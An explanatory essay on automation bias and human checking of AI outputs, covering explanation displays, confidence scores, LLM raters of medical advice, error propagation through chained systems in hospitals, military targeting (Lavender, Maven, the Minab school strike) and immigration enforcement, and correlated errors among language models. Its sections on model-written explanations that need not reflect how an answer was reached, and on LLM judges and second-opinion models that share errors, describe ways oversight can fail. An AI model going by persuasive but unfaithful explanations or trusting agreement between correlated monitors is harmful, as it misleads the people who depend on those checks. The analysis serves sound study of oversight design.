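The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because a line through a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong, whereas a highlighted word in a beer review doesn't prove a suggestion right or wrong. The researchers also gave every wrong suggestion a visibly faulty route, but a real system can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks sound.

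Designers can still use the result to judge a display by asking whether it lets someone spot an error faster than they could by doing the task. For the pharmacist, the equivalent of the line through the wall would be "110 kg (admission form); 50 kg (ward chart)". A hospital could show this even if a neural network had chosen the dose, because it doesn't require knowing how the network works. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) similarly distinguishes displays that explain a prediction from displays that help people verify it.

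The screen could show the pathologist a small picture of every cell that the network had labelled a plasma cell. The pathologist could check 100 of these much faster than all 1,000 cells in the sample. The screen would also have to include some of the rejected cells, perhaps those the network had come closest to labelling as plasma cells, so that the pathologist could catch any it had missed.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a 2025 review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate. They also warn that technical or demanding explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff.

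### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary English, which most people find easier to follow than a heat map. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, so the explanation may describe steps that had little to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

Such reasons can still be useful if they contain something to check. Here are two invented explanations for the pharmacist's 550 milligrams:

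- "The patient weighs 110 kg. The usual dose is 5 mg per kg. The dose is therefore 550 mg."
- "This dose is appropriate for the patient's weight and kidney function and follows standard guidance."

Anyone who compares the first explanation with the ward chart will see that the weight is wrong, even if the model never multiplied 110 by 5. The second explanation sounds just as competent but gives the pharmacist no figure to check against the chart.

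The format of an explanation seems to matter. In a recent randomised experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, typing their diagnoses in their own words. Advice from a language model improved their accuracy most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed several possible diagnoses instead, the radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice.

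One plausible explanation is that a radiologist can compare each step with the image and stop at the first one that doesn't match. A list of possibilities may look thorough without allowing this check. But this result could also have the flaw that Bansal and Wu's team found in earlier studies, if most of the advice was right and the step-by-step format was simply more persuasive.

On the law-school questions, when the AI system recommended a wrong option, people who read a short argument for it did worse than people who saw only the system's confidence. Bansal and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, including the arguments for wrong options, because no automated method could produce reasonable ones at the time. The result gives some reason for concern because today's language models can produce arguments like these for almost any answer, in any quantity.

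### How confident the system is

Operators can use a confidence figure to decide which answers to check, although it doesn't explain why an answer might be wrong. The beer and book reviews show that choosing answers this way can work well. For each set of 50 reviews, the researchers split the system's answers at its median confidence, about 89%.

| System's confidence | Reviews | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
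| Above the median | 25 | 1 |
| Below the median | 25 | 7 |

Someone who checked only the lower half would have looked at seven of the eight wrong answers with half the work, without needing to understand the model.

The model's raw confidence figures were poorly calibrated, so the researchers first had to correct them using other reviews with known answers. A hospital that buys a system may not have cases with known answers from its own patients to make the same correction. The experiment also does not show how much the confidence figures contributed to the rise from 82% to 89% on the beer reviews, because no group saw the system's answers without them.

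Confidence figures are least reliable on unfamiliar cases, where operators need them most. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that language models he tested gave fluent recommendations for patients unlike any in their training data, with the same numeric confidence as for a textbook case. This is an observation from an interview, not a measured error rate, but a doctor could not detect such a failure from the screen.

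### Deciding before seeing the answer

The other displays all show people the system's answer from the start, and people may not study the information that comes with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think first. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers, but in a quarter of cases it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

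Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, one with a confidence figure and one without. Three other designs used interventions called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people's habit of accepting the first plausible answer. One made people decide before seeing the suggestion, then let them revise their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the share of cases in which people picked the right ingredient to replace. The middle column is a rough calculation from the other two.

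| Design | System wrong | System right | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

When the system was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, though people using them still did far worse than people who had no AI. Across all cases, the designs made no significant difference to accuracy. They seem to have made people slightly less willing to accept good suggestions, which were three times as common as bad ones. A hospital would benefit from these designs only if the errors they prevented were worse than the ones they added.

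The study gives little evidence about deciding first in particular, although it is often cited in favour of that design. The researchers combined the three forcing designs for their main comparisons and found no significant differences among them. Adding a confidence figure to the explanation made no significant difference either.

People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex. A hospital that lets its staff choose the display they like most could therefore end up with the one that helps them least in catching errors.

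The apartment experiments offer some indirect support for deciding first. In one of them, people priced all the apartments before they saw the model, and those who then saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes about as well as everyone else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that making their own estimates had led people to notice the extra bathrooms. But this experiment also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, such as having a shorter practice phase and no longer asking people to guess the model's price.

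With language models, the order may matter less on average. In a trial of a system designed for joint diagnosis, 70 clinicians gave their own assessment either before or after seeing the AI's. Those who went first scored 82% and those who went second scored 85%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The scores for the two orders were statistically comparable. In both, the system also summarized where the two assessments agreed and differed, which may have helped more than the order did. The average scores also don't show in which order clinicians accepted more wrong advice.

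Deciding first also removes much of the reason for having the program, because a pharmacist who works out every dose by hand saves no time. The pharmacist will look for shortcuts, such as copying the weight from the admission form. The pharmacist's answer would then match the program's 550 milligrams, and the agreement would make both look right. A hospital could limit the extra work by asking for a first answer only on high-risk drugs and a random sample of other prescriptions. It would also have to make sure that the pharmacist got the weight from a different source than the program did.

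### A colour-coded rating from three other models

The most encouraging recent result comes from a display that combines several of these ideas. Qazi and colleagues asked 72 doctors with some training in AI to diagnose six fictitious patients. For each patient, the doctors could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

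Half the doctors were a control group and saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in marked the diagnostic reasoning.

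Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The group's earlier trial found a 14-point gap, but it used a different version of ChatGPT and a different comparison group, so the two results don't establish that the cues undo about half the damage.

The trial also can't show which cue produced the benefit. The rating is the more likely cause, because doctors can read it at a glance and it can help them identify the three flawed recommendations. The benchmark figure is the same for every patient, so it can only make doctors more careful in general. Confirming this explanation would require a trial with separate groups for each cue.

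#### When the rating is wrong

A rating that draws attention to some recommendations also draws it away from others. Suppose that 20 recommendations are wrong and that doctors who see no rating reject 8 of them (40%). With a colour-coded rating, they reject 70% of the wrong recommendations marked red but only 20% of the rest, because the more favourable colours reassure them. The rating then increases the number of wrong recommendations they reject only if it marks more than 8 of the 20 red.

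| Wrong recommendations marked red | Rejected with a red light | Rejected with a favourable colour | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 11.2 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 8 of 20 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 4 of 20 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 6 |

With these invented figures, showing doctors a rating that marks fewer than 8 of the 20 errors is worse than showing them no rating. Even the best rating in the table makes doctors less likely to reject the four errors it misses. It is reasonable to assume that a favourable colour reassures people, because volunteers who had seen the label "same person" needed less resemblance to call two faces a match.

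Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the ratings or not. No group received deliberately misleading ratings, so the 7.6 points don't show what happens when a rating is wrong. The researchers planned to compare red lights, which marked ratings below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, with orange lights, which marked ratings above it, and expected the red ones to help more. If any of the planted errors received an orange light, that comparison would give some idea of how doctors cope when the rating understates a problem. But with only three planted errors, it would rest on one or two cases of each colour.

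Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice by hand, so nothing in particular would have led the three rating models to make the same mistake. When ChatGPT makes an error on its own, perhaps because many medical websites repeat the same outdated advice, models from other companies may have been trained on those websites too, and may rate the answer highly.

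Averaging the three models' scores discards information that could help. Scores of 70, 70 and 70 have the same average as scores of 95, 95 and 20, but in the second case one model has either detected a serious problem or made a mistake, and a doctor would probably want to know. Showing the lowest score beside the average would reveal the disagreement and take almost no extra time to read, though it would also produce more false alarms.

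## Chains of systems: how one system's error becomes the next one's input

The three models that rated ChatGPT's advice were all given the same recommendation. Organisations also connect systems in series, each using the previous one's output. Suppose the hospital replaces its admission clerks with software. One program reads the patient's weight from a handwritten referral letter, a second matches the letter to a patient record, and the dosing program uses the weight and the record to recommend a dose. The pharmacist sees only the dosing program's screen, which shows a dose and "Confidence: 95%".

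Suppose the letter reader is right 90% of the time, the record matcher 90% and the dosing program 95%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 letters as they pass through the chain.

| Stage | Still right on arrival | New errors | Still right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weight | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Matching the record | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Recommending the dose | 810 | 40.5 | 769.5 |

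The chain as a whole is right in

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

of cases, which leaves about 230 wrong doses. The 95% on the screen is accurate in a narrow sense, because it is how often the dosing program is right when it receives the right weight and the right record. But a pharmacist who takes it as the chance that this dose is right will expect 50 errors instead of 230.

### When the assumptions fail

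The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a letter that the first program misreads is no more likely than any other to cause an error in a later program. It also assumes that nobody corrects the programs' errors.

The errors may not be independent, because a smudged letter is hard to read and also hard to match. The chain is most accurate when all the errors fall on the same 100 letters. It is then right 90% of the time, the same as its worst component, and it can't do better unless errors are corrected. It is least accurate when no letter causes more than one error, so that 250 doses are wrong and the chain is right 75% of the time.

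Correction can change the result more. If the pharmacist checked every dose against the patient and caught 80% of the errors, about 46 of the 230 would get through, and the final results would be right 95% of the time. A check halfway along the chain helps less. If the record matcher flagged half the misread weights because they differed from earlier ones, and a person then corrected them, the final results would be right 81% of the time.

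The figures for the components may be too high. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that performance in real use is necessarily lower than in tests, because test data captures only part of the world. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since a vendor could test on unusually hard cases. But the record matcher's vendor may have tested it on letters that people had carefully typed out. If it is right on only 80% of what the letter reader passes to it, the accuracy of the whole chain falls to 68%.

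### Doubts that disappear at the handover

The letter reader may calculate a 99% chance that one letter gives the weight as 75 kilograms. For another letter with an unclear first digit, it may calculate a 55% chance of 75 and a 45% chance of 15. The record matcher accepts only one number, so it receives "75" for both letters. If these probabilities are well calibrated, the first patient's dose has about an 85% chance of being right and the second patient's only 47%, but the pharmacist sees 95% for both.

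People drop doubts too. An analyst may write "possibly a barracks", for example, and a colleague may shorten it to "barracks" for a slide. Some of this is deliberate, because nobody could work with every detail from every earlier stage. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that complex systems have increasingly shielded people from the underlying data, partly by design. In her example of this working well, US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. But those pilots watch the launch and know within seconds whether it has worked, whereas the pharmacist may never learn that a weight was doubtful.

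Passing the probabilities along would help the second patient only if the next program could accept them and had a rule for using them, such as holding any letter with a probability below 90% until a person has read it. Other reasons for doubt, such as the date of a photograph or a colleague's remark, aren't numbers, and a program designed to receive a category or a score will probably leave them out.

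### Why knowing one part is not enough

Suppose the pharmacist has used the dosing program for so long that they recognise every error it makes. When the program received only correct inputs, they could recognise every wrong dose. In the chain, the program makes errors on 50 of the 1,000 cases, including about ten that were already wrong when they reached it. The pharmacist can therefore recognise only 50 of about 230 wrong doses. Adding the two earlier programs reduced reliability from 95% to 77%, but reduced the share of wrong doses the pharmacist can recognise from 100% to 22%.

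| Whose errors the pharmacist recognises | Cases set aside | Share of the rest that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77% |
| The dosing program's | 50 | 81% |
| The letter reader's | 100 | 85.5% |
| All three programs' | about 230 | 100% |

Knowing the letter reader would help the pharmacist more than knowing the dosing program, though the dosing program is the one on the screen.

Someone who had studied each program separately could still miss an error caused by the way they interact. Suppose the dosing program flags any weight that doesn't fit the patient's age. The letter reader misreads a three-year-old's weight of 15 kilograms as 75. The dosing program would normally flag this, but the record matcher has attached the letter to the child's father, who has the same name. Because 75 kilograms is normal for a man of 35, no warning appears, and the pharmacist approves five times the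 right dose. The pharmacist may have trusted the dose partly because they knew about the age check.

If each of the three programs can fail in five ways, an operator could learn the 15 kinds of failure one by one. But the chain has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations, because each program may be working or failing in one of its five ways. Most of these are probably predictable, but somebody has to test the whole chain to find the ones that aren't. If each vendor updates its program four times a year, the chain changes about once a month.

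### Dobbe's lessons from system safety

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in software-controlled systems. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its users and the organisation around them, so reliable parts don't guarantee a safe whole. She traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Every program in the hospital's chain could do exactly what its vendor promised, but nobody required the chain to stop when a weight was doubtful.

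This approach begins with a hazard, a state that the system must never be in, such as a nurse about to give a child a dose calculated for an adult. The designers then look for constraints to prevent it and decide who will enforce them. An engineer working only on the record matcher would try to make it more accurate, while designers who start from the hazard might have the nurse weigh the patient before giving a high-risk drug, which would expose the error whichever program had made it.

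Dobbe also argues that whoever controls a process needs four things: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. A human controller's model should include the behaviour of any AI used in the process. The pharmacist has a goal and can refuse a dose, but can't see the handwritten letter and understands only the last program. Telling the pharmacist to be more careful would not make the letter visible or explain the earlier programs.

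A chain's output can also become its own input. Dobbe describes predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen. Police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and developers may use the arrest records to retrain the software. The bias in the old records then reappears in what looks like new evidence.

Dobbe's chapter collects lessons and accidents but doesn't test whether organisations that follow the lessons have fewer accidents. He acknowledges that applying the lessons to AI isn't straightforward. One lesson is that making software more reliable does little for safety. This doesn't fit the hospital's chain, which would be right 93% of the time if the first two programs were right 99% of the time. The lesson fits better when every component works correctly but receives wrong information.

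### Lavender and Gospel

In military targeting, people or automated systems often classify a person or an object, then locate it, then recommend an attack. An error in classification is especially dangerous because a more precise location then makes the attack more likely to hit the wrong target. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had one classification to judge, whereas newer systems can produce thousands.

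In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call described such a chain in Gaza, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000. Another, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man had entered his family's home. A third, Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

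The Israeli military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. *What is Human in Judgment?* partly supports the military's account. It says in a footnote, citing a later Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, that the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted.

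Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in choosing targets is well established, but claims about how long officers spent on each name and how many people they wrongly approved remain allegations. Timestamped records of each approval would settle much of the dispute, but neither side has published any.

The dispute matters less for automation bias than it first appears, because on either account the most important decision came before any reviewer saw a name. If the officers' account is accurate, spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, while ten minutes on each would take about 6,200. Somebody with authority chose the faster pace. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, they also accepted that about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked. An officer working under those orders may know exactly how often Lavender is wrong, so better training would change little.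 It would be automation bias if officers had the time, evidence and authority to reject a name and still approved it without looking. If the footnote is right instead, a commander still chose the confidence levels.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, puts much of the chain into one program. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture, finds the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes a weapon and a direction of attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" and can now do everything from one.

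This is a real gain, since information can be lost each time it moves from one system to another. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that one US Army corps using Maven with twenty people matched the performance of a targeting team of over 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. But a team of twenty has far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

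Unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to Bloomberg gave the fullest account of how the Minab school became a target. The table draws on The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, and on the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

| Link in the chain | What happened there | What reached the next link |
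|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst, 2019 | Noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool | Nothing, because the tool had no connection to the targeting database |
| Later reviews of the building | Several reviews took place over the following years | The old label, because nobody updated the database |
| Maven | Processed the site along with many others | A recommended target for the first day |
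| Targeting staff | Relied on satellite images about seven years old | High confidence that the site was an IRGC facility |
| Specialists in civilian harm | None reviewed the site | No objection |

By about 2017 a wall and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and images from the next year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. Anyone who compared recent images with the label had a good chance of noticing the mistake. But the label seems to have been treated as more certain as it moved along the chain. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, refers to the school's place on "lists of verified targets", although on this account nobody had verified the label for years.

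The accuracy of Maven's image recognition has little to do with this error, because the label came from a database and Maven could have passed it on even if it recognised every object perfectly. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* repeats a claim that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but the figure is undated and Maven has changed a great deal since it began.

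#### Official findings and disputed claims

The United States has published no finding on the strike. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to US responsibility, and Just Security traces the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the target. Officials say the full inquiry has been nearly complete for months. But advisers to Hegseth say they plan to withhold the report until after the November 2026 midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

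A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The finding concerns the duty to verify a target, which applies whatever software the attacker uses.

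Unnamed sources disagree about the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably ordinary human error in wartime. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a similar account from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They say a fixed site like this one would have come from a list people compiled over decades, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have rechecked the site in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack, but without newer images they had little reason to doubt it. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike, because even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

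By September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. These officials had probably seen more evidence than the sources who spoke in March. But they are also anonymous, and an organisation under investigation may have an interest in blaming a tool. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing published so far shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school.

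The two accounts are mostly compatible. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and misplaced confidence in Maven may have stopped others from looking for such mistakes. Chains failed in this way long before AI, as when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Officials had misidentified the building, and the databases meant to protect sensitive sites still listed the embassy at its old address.

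#### Wrong beliefs and orders from above

If Bloomberg's sources are right, some of the staff misunderstood the system in the same way as the pharmacist who thought the dosing program read the whole record. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and someone could have told every user this. After the strike, the company reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These will help only if they can draw on information missing from the database, such as the analyst's remark.

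Other parts of the chain failed because of decisions by senior leaders. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to review each one. Officials also told Bloomberg that Hegseth had cut the staff working to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Review by these specialists was not required. Even an analyst who understood Maven perfectly would have had little time to investigate and hardly anyone to ask.

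A rule of the kind Dobbe recommends could have held the target back whatever the staff believed about Maven. For instance, the military could approve a planned target only after somebody has compared its label with an image less than a year old. With more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, that would have meant a lot of extra work and probably delayed many lawful strikes. Commanders might have rejected the rule for that reason, but they would then have had to decide openly how much risk to accept.

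### A gun alert at a school in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with an empty crisp packet. Software from the company Omnilert, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged him. Omnilert said its reviewers looked at the image and passed it to the school district. The district's security staff decided there was no gun and cancelled the alert.

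The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Several police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him before they discovered the mistake.

People caught this error within minutes, but their correction didn't reach everyone who had received the alert. The principal and the police knew of a possible gun, but not that the security staff had already ruled it out. Omnilert said its process had worked as intended. That may be true of the software, which was designed to show suspicious images to people. The case illustrates Dobbe's point that a system can be unsafe even when its parts work.

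It is also unclear whether the principal showed automation bias. Even a small chance of a gun justifies a quick response, and the principal's mistake was to act on an old message, not to accept the software's judgement over better evidence. Training the principal to distrust the software could delay the response to a real gun. It would be better to send every cancellation to everyone who got the alert and require them to acknowledge it. The district could also have its security staff, who have seen the image, make any call to the police.

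### Linked tools in immigration enforcement

US immigration agents also act on the outputs of several systems. At the border, surveillance towers made by Anduril detect movement, classify the object as a person, a vehicle or an animal, and alert agents when it is probably a person. Froude reports that the Department of Homeland Security doesn't consider the towers "high impact", because the AI merely alerts people to things it was trained to detect. She argues that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

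Froude is right about the dispatch of agents, but errors in this chain are fairly easy to catch. An agent who arrives and finds a cow knows at once that the classification was wrong. Errors about a person's identity, address or legal status are harder to see on arrival.

Inside the country, agents use number-plate readers to track cars, an app called ELITE to map possible targets for deportation, and Mobile Fortify to identify faces. The news site 404 Media has reported that ELITE gives a confidence score for each person's address. This score could easily mislead agents, because an address can be correct even when the person's immigration record is out of date or belongs to someone else. Suppose the record is right 90% of the time and the address 95% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in only about 86% of cases, but an agent who sees "95%" on the map may think it applies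 to everything on the screen. Public evidence shows that agents use these tools, but not how often an error passes from one to another. Agents may transfer errors by hand, for example by typing a name from one app into the next.

Federal policy reviews the tools one at a time, so it can miss their combined effect. A system counts as high impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agents making an arrest might use a plate reader to find a car, a map to choose a street and a phone app to name the driver. Officials could truthfully describe each tool as only one source among several, and so exempt all of them, even if the arrest was based on nothing but these tools. Reviewers could avoid this by taking a sample of arrests and tracing each fact back to the system or person that first supplied it.

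## Agreement between systems that share the same errors

A hospital can also run programs side by side, rather than in a chain where each depends on the one before it, and treat agreement between them as confirmation. Suppose two programs from different companies each mark every prescription as safe or unsafe. Both mark 550 milligrams as safe for the patient who weighs 110 pounds, and the pharmacist approves the dose because two companies' products seem unlikely to make the same mistake. But both programs read the weight from the admission form, so the clerk's error affects both.

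### What agreement is worth

If two systems are each wrong with probability p, the probability that both are wrong on the same case is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation of their errors. When r is 0, an error by one system says nothing about the other, and only p² remains. When r is 1, the systems fail on exactly the same cases, and the sum comes to p. (The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which here is the probability of a double error minus p², divided by p(1 − p).)

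The table applies it to 1,000 prescriptions and two programs that are each wrong on 100 of them. Each program answers either "safe" or "unsafe", so they always agree when both are wrong about the same prescription.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Share wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 10 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 828 | 28 | 144 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 55 | 90 | 6.0% |
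| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

If errors are independent (r = 0), agreement reduces the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1.2%. If r is 0.5, agreement reduces the chance only to 6.0%. In the earlier example of when a check is worthwhile, checking broke even at a 2.5% chance of error. With the same costs, the pharmacist could sensibly skip checking the agreed cases if r were 0 but should check them if r were 0.5.

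The pharmacist can't see r, so frequent agreement can be misleading. At an r of 0.5, the programs disagree on 9% of prescriptions, and 6.0% of their agreed answers are wrong. Two independent programs that are each wrong 4.7% of the time would also disagree on 9%, but only about 0.25% of their agreed answers would be wrong.

### Where shared errors come from

A shared input is the easiest cause to find, because someone only has to ask where each program gets its data. If one of the hospital's programs took the weight from the ward chart instead, the clerk's mistake would make the programs disagree.

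The wording of a question is also an input that systems can share. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four language models from three companies statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. Each model held back from a causal conclusion in at least 91.7% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in at most 18.3% when prompted for practical recommendations. A manager who pastes one request for advice into four chatbots may therefore get four confident answers largely because of how the request was phrased.

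Products with different names may run on the same base model, a general model that companies adapt for particular uses. Separately built systems can also learn from the same data. If two companies train on scans labelled by the same radiologists, both systems will tend to reproduce those radiologists' mistakes. Hard cases, such as blurred scans, produce shared errors even between systems with nothing else in common.

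### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

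When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and architectures. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An organisation that bought both for a second opinion would have learned almost nothing from their agreement about whether an answer was right.

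Some shared errors probably arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this. The cause matters more to researchers than to an operator, because the shared error misleads the operator whatever its cause.

The effect can also build up across organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. Even with 20 firms and a mixture of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random and independently. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, but a recruiter who sees 19 earlier rejections should still not count them as 19 separate judgements.

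Kim's team looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so their percentages can't go into the formula as r. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did estimate r, using newer models as well. Each model judged which of two responses to a prompt was better. The main panel had ten judges, made from five freely available models with two styles of prompt each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

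n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

which comes to about 3.5 for this panel.

Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For two models that are each wrong 8% of the time, the formula gives a 5.1% chance that they are wrong when they agree, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. Choosing leading models from different companies didn't help much, because they had about as many errors in common as three models from Google. The three models from different families that rated ChatGPT's advice for doctors may also have many errors in common.

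The 0.56 may be too high, because a wrong label in the test data counts as a shared error whenever both models are right. If 3% of the labels were wrong, two models that each erred independently on 5% of cases would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the result for their main panel, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels would make little difference.

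#### Why r is not a fixed property of two models

Other studies give very different figures for the same brands. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and reported a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. It put the usual figure among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 other tasks and reported a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. The studies used different versions and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but a hospital can't assume that a published correlation between two products holds for prescriptions.

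Asking the same model again is usually a weaker check than asking a different one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across four sets of questions, the errors in two answers correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 when both came from the same model, and at 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real used the weaker check.

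Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Average correlation can also understate the risk that all the models will be wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in one group were wrong on 3.3% of questions, far more often than their average correlation predicted.

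### What people do with a second opinion

An operator may also use a second opinion badly. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had online workers judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with advice from an AI model. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's judgement of every review. They followed the model's wrong advice less often but rejected more of its right advice. They took longer, and their accuracy did not change significantly. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI model.

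Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement largely to second opinions that disagreed with the model when it was right. Suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 cases and a second adviser is right on 80, with independent errors. They disagree on 26 cases, and the model is right on 18 of those. Someone who switches to the second adviser's answer at every disagreement will lose 18 right answers and gain 8.

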